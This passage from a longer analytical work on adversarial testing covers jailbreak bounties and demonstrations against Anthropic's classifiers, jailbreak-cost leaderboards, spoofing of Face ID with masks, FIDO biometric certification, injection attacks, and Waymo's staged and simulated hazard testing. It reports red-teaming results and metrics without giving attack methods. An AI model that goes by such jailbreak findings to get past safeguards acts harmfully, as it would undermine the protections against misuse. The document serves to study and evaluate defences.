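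Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a success. About 183 took an active part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours. None of their reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. The researchers estimated the hours by dividing the usage logs into short periods, counting those in which each person was active, and adjusting the total using hours that participants reported in a survey. The 90% interval runs from 3,242 to 7,417 hours, and the researchers warn that self-reports may have made the estimate too high.

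Because testers found no failures in 4,720 hours, the data give only a lower limit on the average time to find one. If failures turned up at a steady rate, that limit would be about 1,570 hours, with 95% confidence. But the rate is unlikely to be steady, because testers differ in skill and learn as they go. The prototype was also too strict to be practical, refusing about 44% of ordinary traffic. Redwood's filter could reject a quarter of harmless sentences and remain usable because the model just wrote another, but a chatbot user whose request is refused gets no replacement answer.

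In a public demonstration in February 2025, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get past Anthropic's classifiers on eight questions about chemical weapons, according to the company's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a method that Anthropic judged universal. The company had added cash prizes partway through, so it's hard to tell whether persistence or money led to these successes. Participants also learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. The classifiers stayed the same all week, but outside the demonstration the company could investigate suspicious users and update its defences.

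In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared four versions of the system. They counted a failure as serious if a single method drew out answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| Version | Attempts | Serious failures | Failures per thousand attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 |
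| Single classifier that reads the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 |
| Cheaper two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 |
| Version for general use | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 |

The tester who found the only serious failure in the last version took 30 hours, but all the testers together had spent about 1,736 hours. The total is relevant to a company that faces many attackers of mixed ability, and the 30-hour figure to a company worried about a single capable attacker.

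Cunningham and colleagues made the rate per thousand attempts their main measure because the four versions had received different amounts of testing. Like other hit rates, it can't support fine comparisons when there are only a handful of failures. If the last version had been as weak as the earliest, testers would have had about a 12% chance of finding no more than one failure in 198,000 attempts. The researchers had also changed the rewards and half the questions before testing the last two versions. Skill mattered here too, since no bounty hunter found a universal method against the two-stage version, but outside experts with automated tools did, after substantial effort.

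The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart. The institute's experts needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier model and more than seven hours in the later one. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer. Xander Davies, whose team does this testing, calls time to attack a "pretty rough metric". He explains in *State of Jailbreaks* that the 10-minute result came from a public attack the team already knew, so somebody else had done most of the work of discovery. Times also vary with the subject of the request. Breaking one model's safeguards took about five hours for requests about biological weapons and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests.

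Hours of human work become harder to interpret as software does more of the searching. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, instead estimates how much an attacker would have to pay to break a model's safeguards reliably. FAR.AI ran the same tests on four leading models. Breaking the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300 each, but those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks.

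## Masks, twins and laboratories that test face recognition

In November 2017, the Vietnamese security firm Bkav announced that it had unlocked Apple's new iPhone X with a mask that it said cost $150. The dispute that followed was mostly about how much effort the attack took. Testers in biometrics, the recognition of people by their faces, fingerprints, eyes or voices, already sorted attacks by effort, which chatbot testers would later measure in hours and dollars.

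Apple's *Face ID Security* (2017) describes how Face ID, the iPhone X's face recognition feature, works. The camera first checks that the user's eyes are open and looking at the phone. It then projects more than 30,000 infrared dots to map the shape of the face, and takes an infrared picture. One neural network compares the result with a stored record of the owner's face, while another checks for signs of a photograph or mask. After five failed matches, the phone requires a passcode.

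The two networks perform different checks, which Schuckers (2026) describes in *Challenges in Biometrics* as whether the sample matches the stored reference and whether it comes from a live person. A mask has to defeat both checks, but a twin has to defeat only the first, because a twin is a live person.

### Twins, siblings and children

Apple put the chance that a random person could unlock someone else's phone using Face ID at about 1 in 1,000,000, compared with 1 in 50,000 for its fingerprint reader. It said the probability was "different" for twins and similar-looking siblings, and for children under 13, whose features may not have fully developed. It advised anyone worried about this to use a passcode. Meyer (2017) pointed out in *5 New Things We’ve Learned About Apple’s iPhone X Face ID System* that Apple gave no probability for those groups.

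The omission matters because someone who knows the owner is more likely to pick up a phone than a random stranger is. If 100 strangers each looked at the phone, the chance that any of them would unlock it is about 1 in 10,000. A sister who lives with the owner may have a far better chance. The figure for a random person hardly reflects her chance, because almost everyone in the population is a stranger to the owner.

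*Mom's iPhone X Unlocked by 10-Year-Old's Face* (Korosec, 2017) describes a family who found such a failure by accident. Attaullah Malik and Sana Sherwani had just set up their new phones when their son Ammar walked in. His mother told him he was not going to use hers, but when he picked it up and glanced at it, it unlocked.

The failure was realistic because nobody had made anything to fool the phone or planned a test, and the error was clear because any adult could have told the boy from his mother. One family can't show whether it was a one-off or part of a failure mode. Apple's warning doesn't settle that, since it may cover only children whom the phone confuses with one another. To find out, testers would have to recruit many families and have relatives try each other's phones, which takes patience but no special skill. The Wall Street Journal made a small start and, according to NPR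 (2017), fooled Face ID only with 8-year-old identical triplets.

Such matches could also become more likely within a family over time. If a face narrowly fails to match and someone enters the passcode straight afterwards, the phone adds the new face data to its record to keep up with changes such as a new beard or different make-up. A relative who knows the passcode and looks rather like the owner could therefore shift the record towards their own face. This can hardly explain what happened to the Maliks, who had only just set up the phone.

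### Masks as test data and as training data

At the iPhone X launch in September 2017, the Apple executive Phil Schiller said the Face ID team had worked with professional mask makers and Hollywood make-up artists. According to Inverse's *Everything the iPhone X's Face ID Does to Make Itself Secure*, he said they had helped field-test the system against counterfeit faces. Bkav (2017) quotes him as saying in the launch speech that the engineers had also used the masks to train the neural network.

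Training the network on masks makes those masks less useful for testing it, since only masks it has not trained on, preferably from other makers, can show how well it handles a new one. Apple may well have kept some aside for this purpose, but neither its 2017 guide nor its current one, *Facial matching security*, gives the number of masks, their kinds or how many fooled the system. Each has one sentence on the subject, stating that an additional network defends against photos and masks.

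MacRumors' *U.S. Senator Raises Questions About Security and Privacy of Face ID* (2017) reports that Senator Al Franken had asked Apple directly how Face ID tells a face from a photo or mask. In the part of Apple's reply that MacRumors printed, the answer was nearly the same sentence. Secrecy is defensible here because describing the masks that almost worked would help attackers. Publishing the number of attempts and successes for each broad kind of mask would help them much less.

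### The $150 mask

Outsiders had to run their own tests. WIRED magazine hired a special-effects make-up artist, who spent 17 hours on eyebrow hairs alone. NPR reports that none of the magazine's masks fooled the face-recognition system, and Mobile ID World puts the cost at thousands of dollars.

Bkav received its iPhone X on 5 November and released a video of the unlocking on 10 November. A few days later its vice president, Ngo Tuan Anh, gave Reuters several demonstrations, which Fortune's *A Researcher Says He Fooled Face ID on Apple’s iPhone X* (2017) describes. He unlocked the phone with his face and then with the mask, and it appeared to work each time. But he declined to repeat the process from a fresh setup. He said the phone and mask had to be at very specific angles and that refining the mask could take up to nine hours.

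Journalists had good reasons to doubt that a thief could unlock an iPhone X with a mask, as Bkav said it had. SecurityWeek's *iPhone X's Face ID Bypassed by a Mask* lists several things that Bkav left unclear, including the number of attempts and whether the phone had learned to accept the mask. A thief gets five tries, whereas Bkav admitted to numerous failures and had the phone's owner in the room. The mask's eyes didn't move, so it should have failed the attention check, though Mobile ID World notes that a user can turn that check off. NPR could not verify the claims, and Bkav makes smartphones of its own.

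Bkav replied that its staff had never entered the passcode while making the mask, so the phone could not have learned to accept the mask from near misses. That is a fair answer for the first unlock but a weaker one for later unlocks. Apple says that the phone may also update its record for a time after a successful unlock, so the first unlock with the mask could have made later ones easier. Bkav responded to the objection about the five-try limit by saying that it had published a proof of concept, not instructions for a theft. It named heads of state, billionaires and corporate leaders as the likely targets.

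On 27 November, Bkav showed a second mask, which it priced at about $200. Bkav said that this time it had turned on the highest security settings, enrolled the owner's face and immediately presented the mask, which unlocked the phone. The demonstration addressed the objections about learning and the attention check, and Bkav extended its warning to ordinary users. The evidence still came only from Bkav, and one filmed success doesn't show how often the mask would work.

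WIRED's failure and Bkav's success are compatible, because a handful of failed masks is weak evidence that no mask can work. The $150 price of Bkav's mask is a poor measure of how hard it was to make, since it excludes about a week's work by specialists who had broken face recognition on laptops nine years earlier. Security experts told Reuters that the real issue was how much effort such a hack required.

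### Grading attacks by effort

Biometrics laboratories have a common vocabulary for these tests, much of it from the international standard ISO/IEC 30107. A presentation attack is an attempt to interfere with a system by showing something to its sensor, and the photograph or mask is the attack instrument. Instruments that share a production method, and differ only in whose face or finger they copy, form a "species", or type. Part 3 of the standard covers testing and reporting. Its main measure of a whole system's resistance, the impostor attack presentation accept rate, applies to one type at a time:

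$$\text{attack accept rate} = \frac{\text{attacks of this type that the system accepts}}{\text{all attacks of this type}}.$$

Laboratories also report two ordinary measures. The false accept rate is the share of strangers the system accepts when they show their own faces and don't try to deceive it, and the false reject rate is the share of genuine attempts it rejects. Apple's figure of 1 in 1,000,000 resembles a false accept rate. The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) warns that such a figure gives no information about a dedicated attack.

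FIDO is an industry group that sets standards for signing in without passwords. It grades attacks by what they demand of the attacker, with these criteria and examples for faces:

| | Level A | Level B | Level C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to a day | Up to a week | More than a week |
| Skill | Layperson | Proficient | Expert |
| Equipment | Standard | Standard or specialised | Specialised or custom-made |
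| Access to the victim's features | Easy, such as a photo from social media | Moderate, such as a video or high-quality photo | Difficult, such as three-dimensional data on the face |
| Example | Photo on a phone screen | Paper mask or moving video | Theatrical mask |

An attack is assigned the highest level that any of its features reaches, so an attack that uses cheap materials can still rank at a high level. Bkav said that its mask required professionals with insight into security and AI, which would probably put it in Level C, along with WIRED's masks. FIDO expects to revise the grades as knowledge of an attack spreads, and in 2023 it added deepfake videos, in which software imitates a real person, to its tests for Levels A and B.

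FIDO leaves out the attacker's knowledge of the product and access to it, two factors that other schemes use. It assumes that anyone can buy a phone and practise on it.

### What a certificate covers

FIDO began certifying biometric components in 2018, using independent laboratories that it accredits to test them, according to Biometric Update's *FIDO Alliance launches biometric certification program to grow industry trust*. In 2024 it added a programme for remote face checks, such as when a bank's software compares a new customer's selfie with their passport photo.

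For each product, the laboratory recruits 15 people and chooses 14 types of attack, six from Level A and eight from Level B. It makes one instrument per person for each type, 210 in all, and tries each one ten times. That makes 150 attempts per type and 2,100 per product. The laboratory also has to check that its instruments work, for instance by using one to get past a similar system that has no spoof detection. Without this check, a product could pass just because the laboratory had made bad masks.

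The vendor chooses how strict the system is, but must use the same setting for attackers, strangers and genuine users. This rules out the easiest way to stop every mask, which is to reject nearly everyone. Anthropic's overly strict classifier prototype would have done poorly under an equivalent rule.

A product for signing in to a device may accept at most 15% of the attacks of each type at the lower certification levels and 7% at the higher ones. A remote face check may accept at most 7% of the attacks of each type (10 of the 150 attempts) and 4% of all attacks together (84 of the 2,100).

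The limit for each type matters most when a product has one serious weakness. Suppose a remote face check accepts 60 of the 150 attacks with one kind of paper mask, and none of the other 1,950 attacks. It accepts 2.9% of all 2,100 attacks, which is within the overall limit, but it fails because it accepts 40% of the attacks with that mask, which is over the limit for a single type. An attacker who hears of the weakness will use that mask, and the product's resistance to the other 13 types won't stop them.

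FIDO allows at most five tries on a remote face check. If the tries were independent, an attack that succeeded 2.9% of the time would succeed at least once in five tries about 13% of the time, and the paper mask would do so 92% of the time. The laboratory can also easily lower the average without making the product any safer, by adding more types of attack that fail.

The overall limit rules out products that are mediocre against every type of attack. A product that accepts 10 of the 150 attacks of each type meets every separate limit, but it fails the overall limit because it accepts 140 of 2,100 attacks, or 6.7%.

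Public announcements may give only the average. Biometric Update's *Elan gets Level 2 FIDO Biometric Component Certification from Fime* reports that a fingerprint reader accepted fewer than 1% of 2,100 attacks, against a limit of 7%. That could mean as many as 20 acceptances, and if all 20 had involved the same type of fake finger, the rate for that type would have been 13%. Because the device passed, the public can infer that no type reached 13%, but not which type came closest. The laboratory has to record the worst type in its report, which it is allowed to share only with the vendor and FIDO. The vendor decides whether anyone else sees it.

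A type of attack that succeeds in 10 of 150 attempts can still earn a passing result, yet it would work at least once in five independent tries about 29% of the time. FIDO expects vendors to aim for much stricter results than it requires so that they don't fail through bad luck, and the fingerprint reader's score suggests that some vendors do aim higher.

The procedure is much more systematic than a journalist trying out masks, but a certificate covers less than a customer might assume. Four of the eight Level B attack types must suit the product's technology, which makes the test harder, but the laboratory must give the vendor the recipes for the attacks well before the test, so the vendor can prepare for every one. The test includes no Level C attacks, so a mask like Bkav's could still fool a certified product.

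Certification would probably also miss what happened to the Maliks. Nobody under 18 takes part in the attack tests. To measure the false accept rate, the laboratory compares its recruits with one another. It uses 25 or 100 recruits for a remote face check, and such a group will seldom include twins or a parent and child. The laboratory iBeta (2022) says this part of the testing uses a population that mirrors real-world conditions. That may be true of age and gender among adults, but someone who picks up another person's phone is more likely to be related to its owner than one recruit is to be related to another.

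### Video that bypasses the camera

In an injection attack, the attacker doesn't have to hold a mask up to the camera, but bypasses it and feeds a recording or a deepfake into the software as if the camera had just captured it. The method suits remote identity checks, where no official watches the applicant. It is also easier to repeat on a large scale, according to experts in Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*. Because the software receives the file exactly as the attacker made it, injection also removes one practical obstacle to using altered digital images.

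The $77 million fraud in China had already shown that criminals attack face checks for money. Biometric Update's *Fraud, evolved* reports an early 2026 talk by Chris Allgrove, chief technology officer of Ingenium Biometric Laboratories. He said that defences against presentation attacks were fairly mature and that injection was the industry's main fear for the year. He also mentioned an online community of 45,000 users that shares methods. Allgrove's company tests biometric products, so it benefits from demand for such tests, but standards bodies have also been paying more attention to injection attacks.

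In January 2025, FIDO asked vendors of remote face checks only to document their protections against injection, and laboratories only to check the documents. By the time of Allgrove's talk, it had added injection requirements to its certification of biometric components. CEN's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), a European technical specification, covers tests of injection but not of masks or photographs, which fall under ISO/IEC 30107. ISO/IEC 25456, an international standard that builds on the CEN specification, was still in development in July 2026. European experts expect it to grade injection attacks by complexity and are discussing a minimum list of methods that every test should include.

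The new tests bring together biometrics specialists and security testers, who look for different kinds of results. Hughes, who spoke to Biometric Update about the ISO project, says that the specialists want statistics from large evaluations, while the testers ask "did I get in or not?" Bkav's video showed that someone could get in, while FIDO's 2,100 attempts provide statistics. For injection attacks, a single success can matter more than a success rate, because an attacker who has found a way in can reuse it against many accounts.

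The US Department of Homeland Security is adding deepfakes and AI-generated identity documents to RIVR, its trials of remote identity verification, according to Kimery (2026) in *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs*. In the European Union, providers of officially recognised trust services, such as electronic signatures, have until the end of 2026 to test for presentation and injection attacks, according to Singal (2026) in *QTSPs face end-2026 deadline for biometric attack testing under eIDAS*. Mayhew (2026) reports in *Accredited testing lab options grow as IAD providers seek edge* that the number of qualified laboratories is growing.

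Vendors now advertise their results. Burt (2026), in *IAD from Idemia PS blocks all biometric bypass attempts in BixeLab evaluation*, reports that one company's injection detector stopped every attack a laboratory tried. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of attacks and on how closely they resembled those criminals use. If 150 independent attempts all failed, for example, the true success rate could still be as high as 2%, with 95% confidence, and that limit would apply only to the kinds of attack tested. Allgrove warns that any such evaluation becomes less reassuring as attackers change their methods, and recommends that laboratories repeat the tests regularly and model them on real attacks.

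## Staging road hazards for Waymo's self-driving cars

A driverless car can fail without an attacker, for example when someone drops a box in the road or backs out of a driveway without looking. Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as a project inside Google, has a structured-testing division that stages such hazards. The division's longtime head, Stephanie Villegas, had studied art and worked in a clothing boutique before she became one of the project's test drivers in 2011.

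Alexis Madrigal's 2017 Atlantic report, *Inside Waymo's Secret World for Training Self-Driving Cars*, describes how the division started. Drivers who spent their days on the highways south of San Francisco developed a feel for which situations would be hard for the software. Villegas and a few of these drivers began loading a truck with dummies, traffic cones, tricycles and fake plants, and staging rare situations in the car park of a concert venue near Google's headquarters. Villegas told Business Insider in 2018 that the engineers were delighted when the car knocked over a trash can. Myers and colleagues wanted testers to welcome failures in this way, though here the testers and the builders worked for the same company.

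Concerts kept interrupting the tests, so Villegas found a permanent site at Castle, a former air force base in California's Central Valley. By 2017 it covered 91 acres and had cul-de-sacs, roundabouts, hidden driveways and a railway crossing without trains. At first Waymo left the potholes and faded lines as they were, because many American roads look like that. Employees nicknamed "fauxes" ride bicycles, jaywalk and drive erratically around the cars. Consumer Reports toured the site in 2017 and reported more than 20,000 controlled situations, or "structured tests". In 2020, Waymo counted more than 40,000, not including variations.

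### Spilling boxes in front of a car

In one test that Consumer Reports watched, four fauxes played a sloppy moving crew unloading a truck. They spilled boxes onto the road in front of a Waymo car as an oncoming car approached. The Waymo car stopped short of the boxes, waited for the other car to pass, and drove around them in the opposite lane. The crew then repeated the test twice, slightly changing when the boxes fell.

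A small change in timing can change what the car has to do. If the boxes fall early, it only has to stop and wait, but if they fall late, it has to brake hard, and it can't swerve if the oncoming car is already alongside. Staff can stage only a few of these combinations by hand, so Waymo fed the car's recordings into its simulator, then called Carcraft, where engineers could try many more. Madrigal watched them do this with a four-way stop. They entered plausible ranges for when each car, cyclist and pedestrian arrived, how long each one paused and how fast each one moved. The software then ran all 800 combinations.

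In most simulations in 2017, the software identified pedestrians for the virtual car, so the car didn't have to recognise them from its sensor readings. Simulating a spill this way tests how the car responds to a box but not whether it detects the box, while a track test covers both. Waymo also checks the simulator's accuracy by restaging on the track some scenarios that its software has already handled in simulation.

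Villegas wouldn't tell Consumer Reports how many times her team repeats a test, but she said they continue until the car has learned what it needs to. The spilled boxes therefore provide development data as well as test data, and the team needs a new kind of spill to test whether the car can handle debris in general.

Press demonstrations are even weaker evidence. Axios' *Inside Waymo's self-driving car testing grounds* (2017) describes a smooth ride at Castle with nobody in the driver's seat, but notes that the route was preset and highly practised.

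### Whether anyone jumps out of a portable toilet

Some of the staged events look contrived. Let's Talk Autonomous Driving's *Waymo's Closed-Course Facility* lists people jumping out of canvas bags or portable toilets at the roadside, skateboarders lying on their boards, and people throwing stacks of paper in front of the car's sensors. Waymo said in 2020 that its library included events its staff had only imagined and others that happen once in hundreds of millions of miles.

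The size of the fleet is one reason to test such rare events. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the company's cars have driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver. If an event happens on average once in 200 million miles, a fleet that drives that far has about a 63% chance of encountering it at least once. A company that plans to keep expanding therefore has to consider events that an individual motorist could safely ignore.

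An odd event can also stand in for a common one. People do step out of portable toilets beside roadworks, and someone leaping from a canvas bag resembles anyone suddenly appearing from behind something solid. Waymo says it wants to teach its software fundamental skills, not responses to individual situations. Testers can check whether an odd failure reflects a general weakness by replacing the bag with a parked van. If the car also fails to react in time to a person stepping out from behind the van, the original failure matters even if that exact event never happens on a real road.

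The argument against such tests is that they focus effort on the wrong difficulties. Madrigal writes that the hard part turned out to be driving confidently and reliably through the endless variation of normal traffic, not the far-fetched scenes people imagine. Villegas's team learned this when a car in Austin, Texas, came to a two-lane roundabout. Castle had only a single-lane one, which the team had thought was enough. The car had trouble with the speed and complexity of the traffic in Austin, so the team built a two-lane roundabout at Castle. That test was realistic because the car had already failed in the same situation on a public road.

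The team also draws on more ordinary sources. It starts from 37 types of situation that commonly lead to crashes, which NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, recommends for testing. The list is based on almost 6 million police-reported crashes. The team also stages mundane annoyances, such as a garbage truck that stops every hundred feet on a narrow street and leaves empty cans lying about.

### Taking scenarios from crashes and city streets

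Since 2016, Waymo has been developing a more systematic programme called Collision Avoidance Testing. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) explains that the programme exists because a driverless car should have some ability, "within reason", to avoid crashes that other people's behaviour would cause. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company chooses the test scenarios and decides how much ability is reasonable.

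Engineers begin by listing combinations of road users, positions, manoeuvres and road features. They discard any combination that can't lead to a collision or can't occur in the service area. They then compare the list with records of human crashes to check that it covers every known type. Police reports often lack detail about the seconds before a crash, so the engineers supplement them with dashboard-camera footage and studies that recorded ordinary people's driving. They also use recordings of surrounding traffic from Waymo's own cars.

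Those recordings were especially useful when Waymo prepared to expand from the suburbs around Chandler, Arizona, to San Francisco and central Phoenix. Dangerous encounters are too rare to count directly, so the team counted conditions that could lead to them and added scenarios where the Chandler collection had too few.

| Condition | How much more common than in Chandler | Example of an added scenario |
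|---|---|---|
| More than 20 pedestrians within 10 seconds | 50 times (San Francisco) | A pedestrian breaks out of a crowd into the car's path |
| Scooter or skateboard riders passing fast and close | 17 times | A scooter rider suddenly leaves a crosswalk |
| Street parking | 34% more | A person jumps from the back of a double-parked delivery truck |

Few of the testers in the earlier cases had counts like these. Waymo can show that crowds are common in San Francisco, so a pedestrian leaving a crowd is a realistic hazard even if its cars have rarely encountered that situation.

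Most recorded encounters are too easy to test an emergency response, so the engineers make them harder. Waymo says they usually stage a scenario safely at Castle, record it, and then change the other road users' speeds or positions in simulation until the car would probably need to brake or swerve urgently. Mannequins replace people in the more dangerous scenes. For events that are too fast or impractical to stage, such as those involving a light-rail train, engineers simulate everything, including the sensor readings. Unlike most of the 2017 simulations, these require the software to recognise what is in front of the car.

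The adjustments make the scenarios more informative but also mean the mix no longer matches real traffic. Kusano and colleagues don't weight scenarios by how often they occur, and they say the programme isn't meant to estimate a crash rate.

### A reference driver who is always alert

A car that hits a pedestrian in such a test may have reacted badly, or it may have been unable to avoid the collision. To tell the two apart, Waymo runs the same scenario with a simulated human driver called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, eyes on the conflict". A conflict is a situation in which road users will collide unless one of them acts. NIEON is always sober, awake and watching the road ahead. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* (2022) acknowledges that no human driver is like that all the time.

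Even an attentive driver needs time to react, and the amount depends on how the danger develops. If the car in front suddenly brakes hard, a driver responds quickly. If a car drifts slowly out of its lane, the driver takes longer to realise that something is wrong. Waymo's researchers measured this in recordings of real drivers who had their eyes on the road, and fitted a straight line:

$$t_{\text{response}} = a + b\,t_{\text{ramp}}.$$

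Here $t_{\text{ramp}}$ is the time from the first sign of surprising behaviour to the point at which the surprise is complete, and the constants $a$ and $b$ come from the recordings. Lowering $a$ makes NIEON react faster in every scenario, similar to choosing a quicker driver from the population. Waymo uses a lower value for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists, which makes that part of the test stricter. After the delay, the simulation tries braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, and counts the best outcome as NIEON's result, although a real driver would have to choose one without knowing how it would turn out.

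If NIEON crashes too, Waymo regards the crash as one that a good driver couldn't reasonably have prevented. If NIEON avoids the crash and the Waymo car doesn't, the car has done worse than it should. Waymo's engineers also use NIEON to choose scenarios. They run each group of scenarios with several reaction times and check whether slower versions crash significantly more often. If not, the group contains too few scenarios in which skill makes a difference, and the engineers add more.

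Waymo's own software plays no part in the selection check, which avoids one of the problems that Bowman and Phang and colleagues found in tests built from a particular model's mistakes. Engineers can therefore compare one release with the next on the same scenarios. This approach is worse at finding new kinds of failure than a search that adapts to the software's weaknesses. Kusano and colleagues leave that search to other programmes, including one that replays huge amounts of past driving with new software.

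NIEON drives exactly as the Waymo car did until the conflict begins, so it is a benchmark only for the last moments before a possible crash. If the car passes a crowd too fast and a pedestrian steps out, NIEON starts from the same speed and may crash as well. The comparison would then fail to show that a more careful approach would have prevented the collision. The car can also miss out on credit for slowing down early, because NIEON then starts from the lower speed too.

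### Results of the tests

Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2022) published the first comparison with NIEON in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*. They reconstructed fatal crashes that had happened around Chandler over ten years, then simulated them with the Waymo software in place of a driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake. In 16 of the simulations, the software entered a conflict that required urgent action. It prevented 12 of those collisions, and NIEON prevented 10. The researchers estimated that the software removed 93% of the risk of serious injury and NIEON removed 84%. The software reduced injury risk more than NIEON in all 16 cases, which is more persuasive than a difference of two collisions, but the sample is tiny.

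The test for San Francisco and Phoenix used more than 13,000 scenarios, 48% of them involving a pedestrian or cyclist and the rest another vehicle. Waymo sorted them into 35 groups by the type of conflict. To pass, the software had to have no more collisions and no more likely serious injuries than NIEON in each group, in all the vehicle scenarios combined, and in all the pedestrian and cyclist scenarios combined. A collision counted as a likely serious injury if the estimated probability of serious injury reached 5% for a crash between vehicles, 10% for most people outside a car, or 1.5% for a child on foot.

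The software met all these requirements. The separate limits serve the same purpose as FIDO's limit for each type of mask, but the software could still pass with a weakness within a group. In an average-sized group of about 370 scenarios, NIEON might collide 40 times and the Waymo car 38 times. The car would pass even if 10 of its collisions were in scenarios that NIEON handled safely. Kusano and colleagues argue that no driver could beat NIEON in every variation, partly because NIEON is always given the best of its three manoeuvres.

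The paper doesn't report how many collisions each driver had or what reaction times Waymo chose for NIEON, so readers can't tell whether the software passed easily or narrowly, or how much a slightly quicker NIEON would have changed the outcome.

Simulated results are useful only if the real car behaves the same way. Before starting each new service, Waymo repeats about 70 of the scenarios on a track, running the same software and using soft mannequins that the car can safely hit. The simulator passes this check if it produces at least as many collisions as the track does, and if the simulated car is level with or ahead of the real one in most runs. Errors that make the car look worse are therefore more acceptable than errors that make it look better. The check covers only scenarios with soft targets, so it leaves out high-speed crashes between cars.

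Waymo also checked its existing collection against road tests in which a human driver sat behind the wheel and sometimes took over. It simulated what would have happened if the driver hadn't, and reviewed 419 events in which the car would have collided after someone else made a surprising move. The collection didn't cover 106 of these events, or 25%. In 46 of the 106, a vehicle had left a parking space or driveway in a way the team hadn't anticipated.

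After years of crash records, expert analysis and staged accidents, a large share of the gaps were still variations on everyday manoeuvres, such as pulling out of a parking space. This supports Madrigal's remark about normal traffic and suggests that the number of scenarios is a poor measure of coverage. Waymo added scenarios for the missing events, but driveways in a new city may reveal more gaps.

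By design, the programme also doesn't test what happens when a sensor breaks, and it covers only danger that someone else creates. It therefore wouldn't cover a car illegally passing a stopped school bus, as Waymo's cars later did in Austin, because the car itself creates the danger. Waymo tests ordinary driving skills and equipment faults in other programmes, so it never intended a good result in this one to be enough to show that the car is safe.

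### An automated critic

By late 2025, Waymo no longer relied mainly on drivers and engineers to notice poor driving. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes a system called the Critic, which reviews the fleet's driving records and flags events ranging from interesting situations to clear mistakes. Software then generates a better response to each event, and engineers use these examples to train the driving model. The retrained model drives through the event again in simulation, and the Critic checks whether the problem is gone. Waymo releases the update only after a wider safety review.

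The Critic's test cases come from what cars have already done in traffic, whereas Villegas started with a driver's hunch about what might be hard. Every flagged event is realistic in the sense that it happened, and the company can count how often similar events occur. The method also suits a fleet that drives too much for people to review, since Waymo put its driverless mileage at well over 100 million in that post. Its weakness is that a car has to drive badly on a public road before the Critic can flag anything. Simulation helps a little, because engineers can take a real scene and change the weather, the time of day or the behaviour of other road users.

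The Critic may also miss the same hazards as the driving software, because Waymo adapts the Driver, the Simulator and the Critic from the same underlying AI model. If that model doesn't recognise a hazard, the Simulator may never produce it, the Driver may handle it badly, and the Critic may not flag the mistake. Kazoom and colleagues' automatic judges had a similar problem. However, the Critic reviews an event after it is over, when a near miss may be easier to recognise. A separate program in the car also checks each planned path before the car follows it. Waymo gives no figures for how much poor driving the Critic catches or misses.

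Waymo also continues to run physical tests. *Waymo buys Phoenix-area testing grounds* (Vanek, 2026) reported in June that the company had paid $220 million for Chrysler's former proving grounds, which gives it nearly 5,500 acres of test facilities in Arizona.

### Tests that the company marks itself

Waymo chooses the hazards, sets NIEON's reaction times, runs the simulator and decides which results to publish. Its employees wrote both the NIEON paper and the Collision Avoidance Testing paper. The published methods are detailed enough for outsiders to criticise, as the 106 missing events show, but outsiders can't rerun the tests. Waymo also has reasons to publish besides informing researchers. In *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny*, Jones (2025) describes the post about the Critic as an attempt to build trust after several incidents in which pets died.

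An obvious remedy is to use tests written by someone else. In *Challenges for the Evaluation of Automated Driving Systems*, Schnelle, Kusano and colleagues ran a Waymo car through tests that NHTSA and the European safety-rating body Euro NCAP had written for driver-assistance features. In one test, a child mannequin runs out from behind parked cars. The Waymo car detected the mannequin before it started moving and slowed so early that no emergency arose, so the researchers had to add more obstructions to hide the mannequin. In other tests, they blocked the car's view with a taller vehicle or had another car cut in at 3 metres instead of 7.5. The Waymo car avoided a collision in every run.

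Schnelle and colleagues, who all work for Waymo, conclude that such tests can't be applied to driverless cars without changes and are far from sufficient to show that one is safe. Their criticism is reasonable, because a track test covers few situations and a car that slows down early never faces the intended emergency. They also had to edit the car's digital map of the track to stop the car from slowing for an intersection, and they warn that someone could tamper with the results by using a specially made map. But they prefer a programme like Waymo's own, and the problems they describe don't prevent an independent laboratory from choosing the scenarios or checking the simulator.

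For now, much of the outside evidence comes from public roads. Waymo reports less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers have, but that is only an average. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that its cars, now in 15 American cities, keep encountering situations they are not prepared for. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that California issued the order in November 2026. Waymo said the stoppage followed recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. The 2022 tests don't show how the cars handle freeway construction, because they covered streets with speed limits of up to 30 miles an hour. Roadworks are a common hazard, though, and Castle has had traffic cones from the start.

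## The school-bus failures that Austin's bus cameras recorded

In 2024, the school district in Austin, Texas, fitted cameras to all 519 of its buses to catch drivers who pass them while children are getting on or off. Texas law requires drivers to stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus that is showing its stop signals. On Austin's buses, these are flashing red lights and stop signs on arms that swing out from the side. In the school year that began in August 2025, the cameras repeatedly recorded Waymo's driverless cars breaking this law in ordinary traffic.

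Austin's school-bus cameras automatically send footage of an apparent violation to a contractor, BusPatrol, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. The car's registered owner, in these cases Waymo, then receives a citation by mail.

### A change in one part of the software

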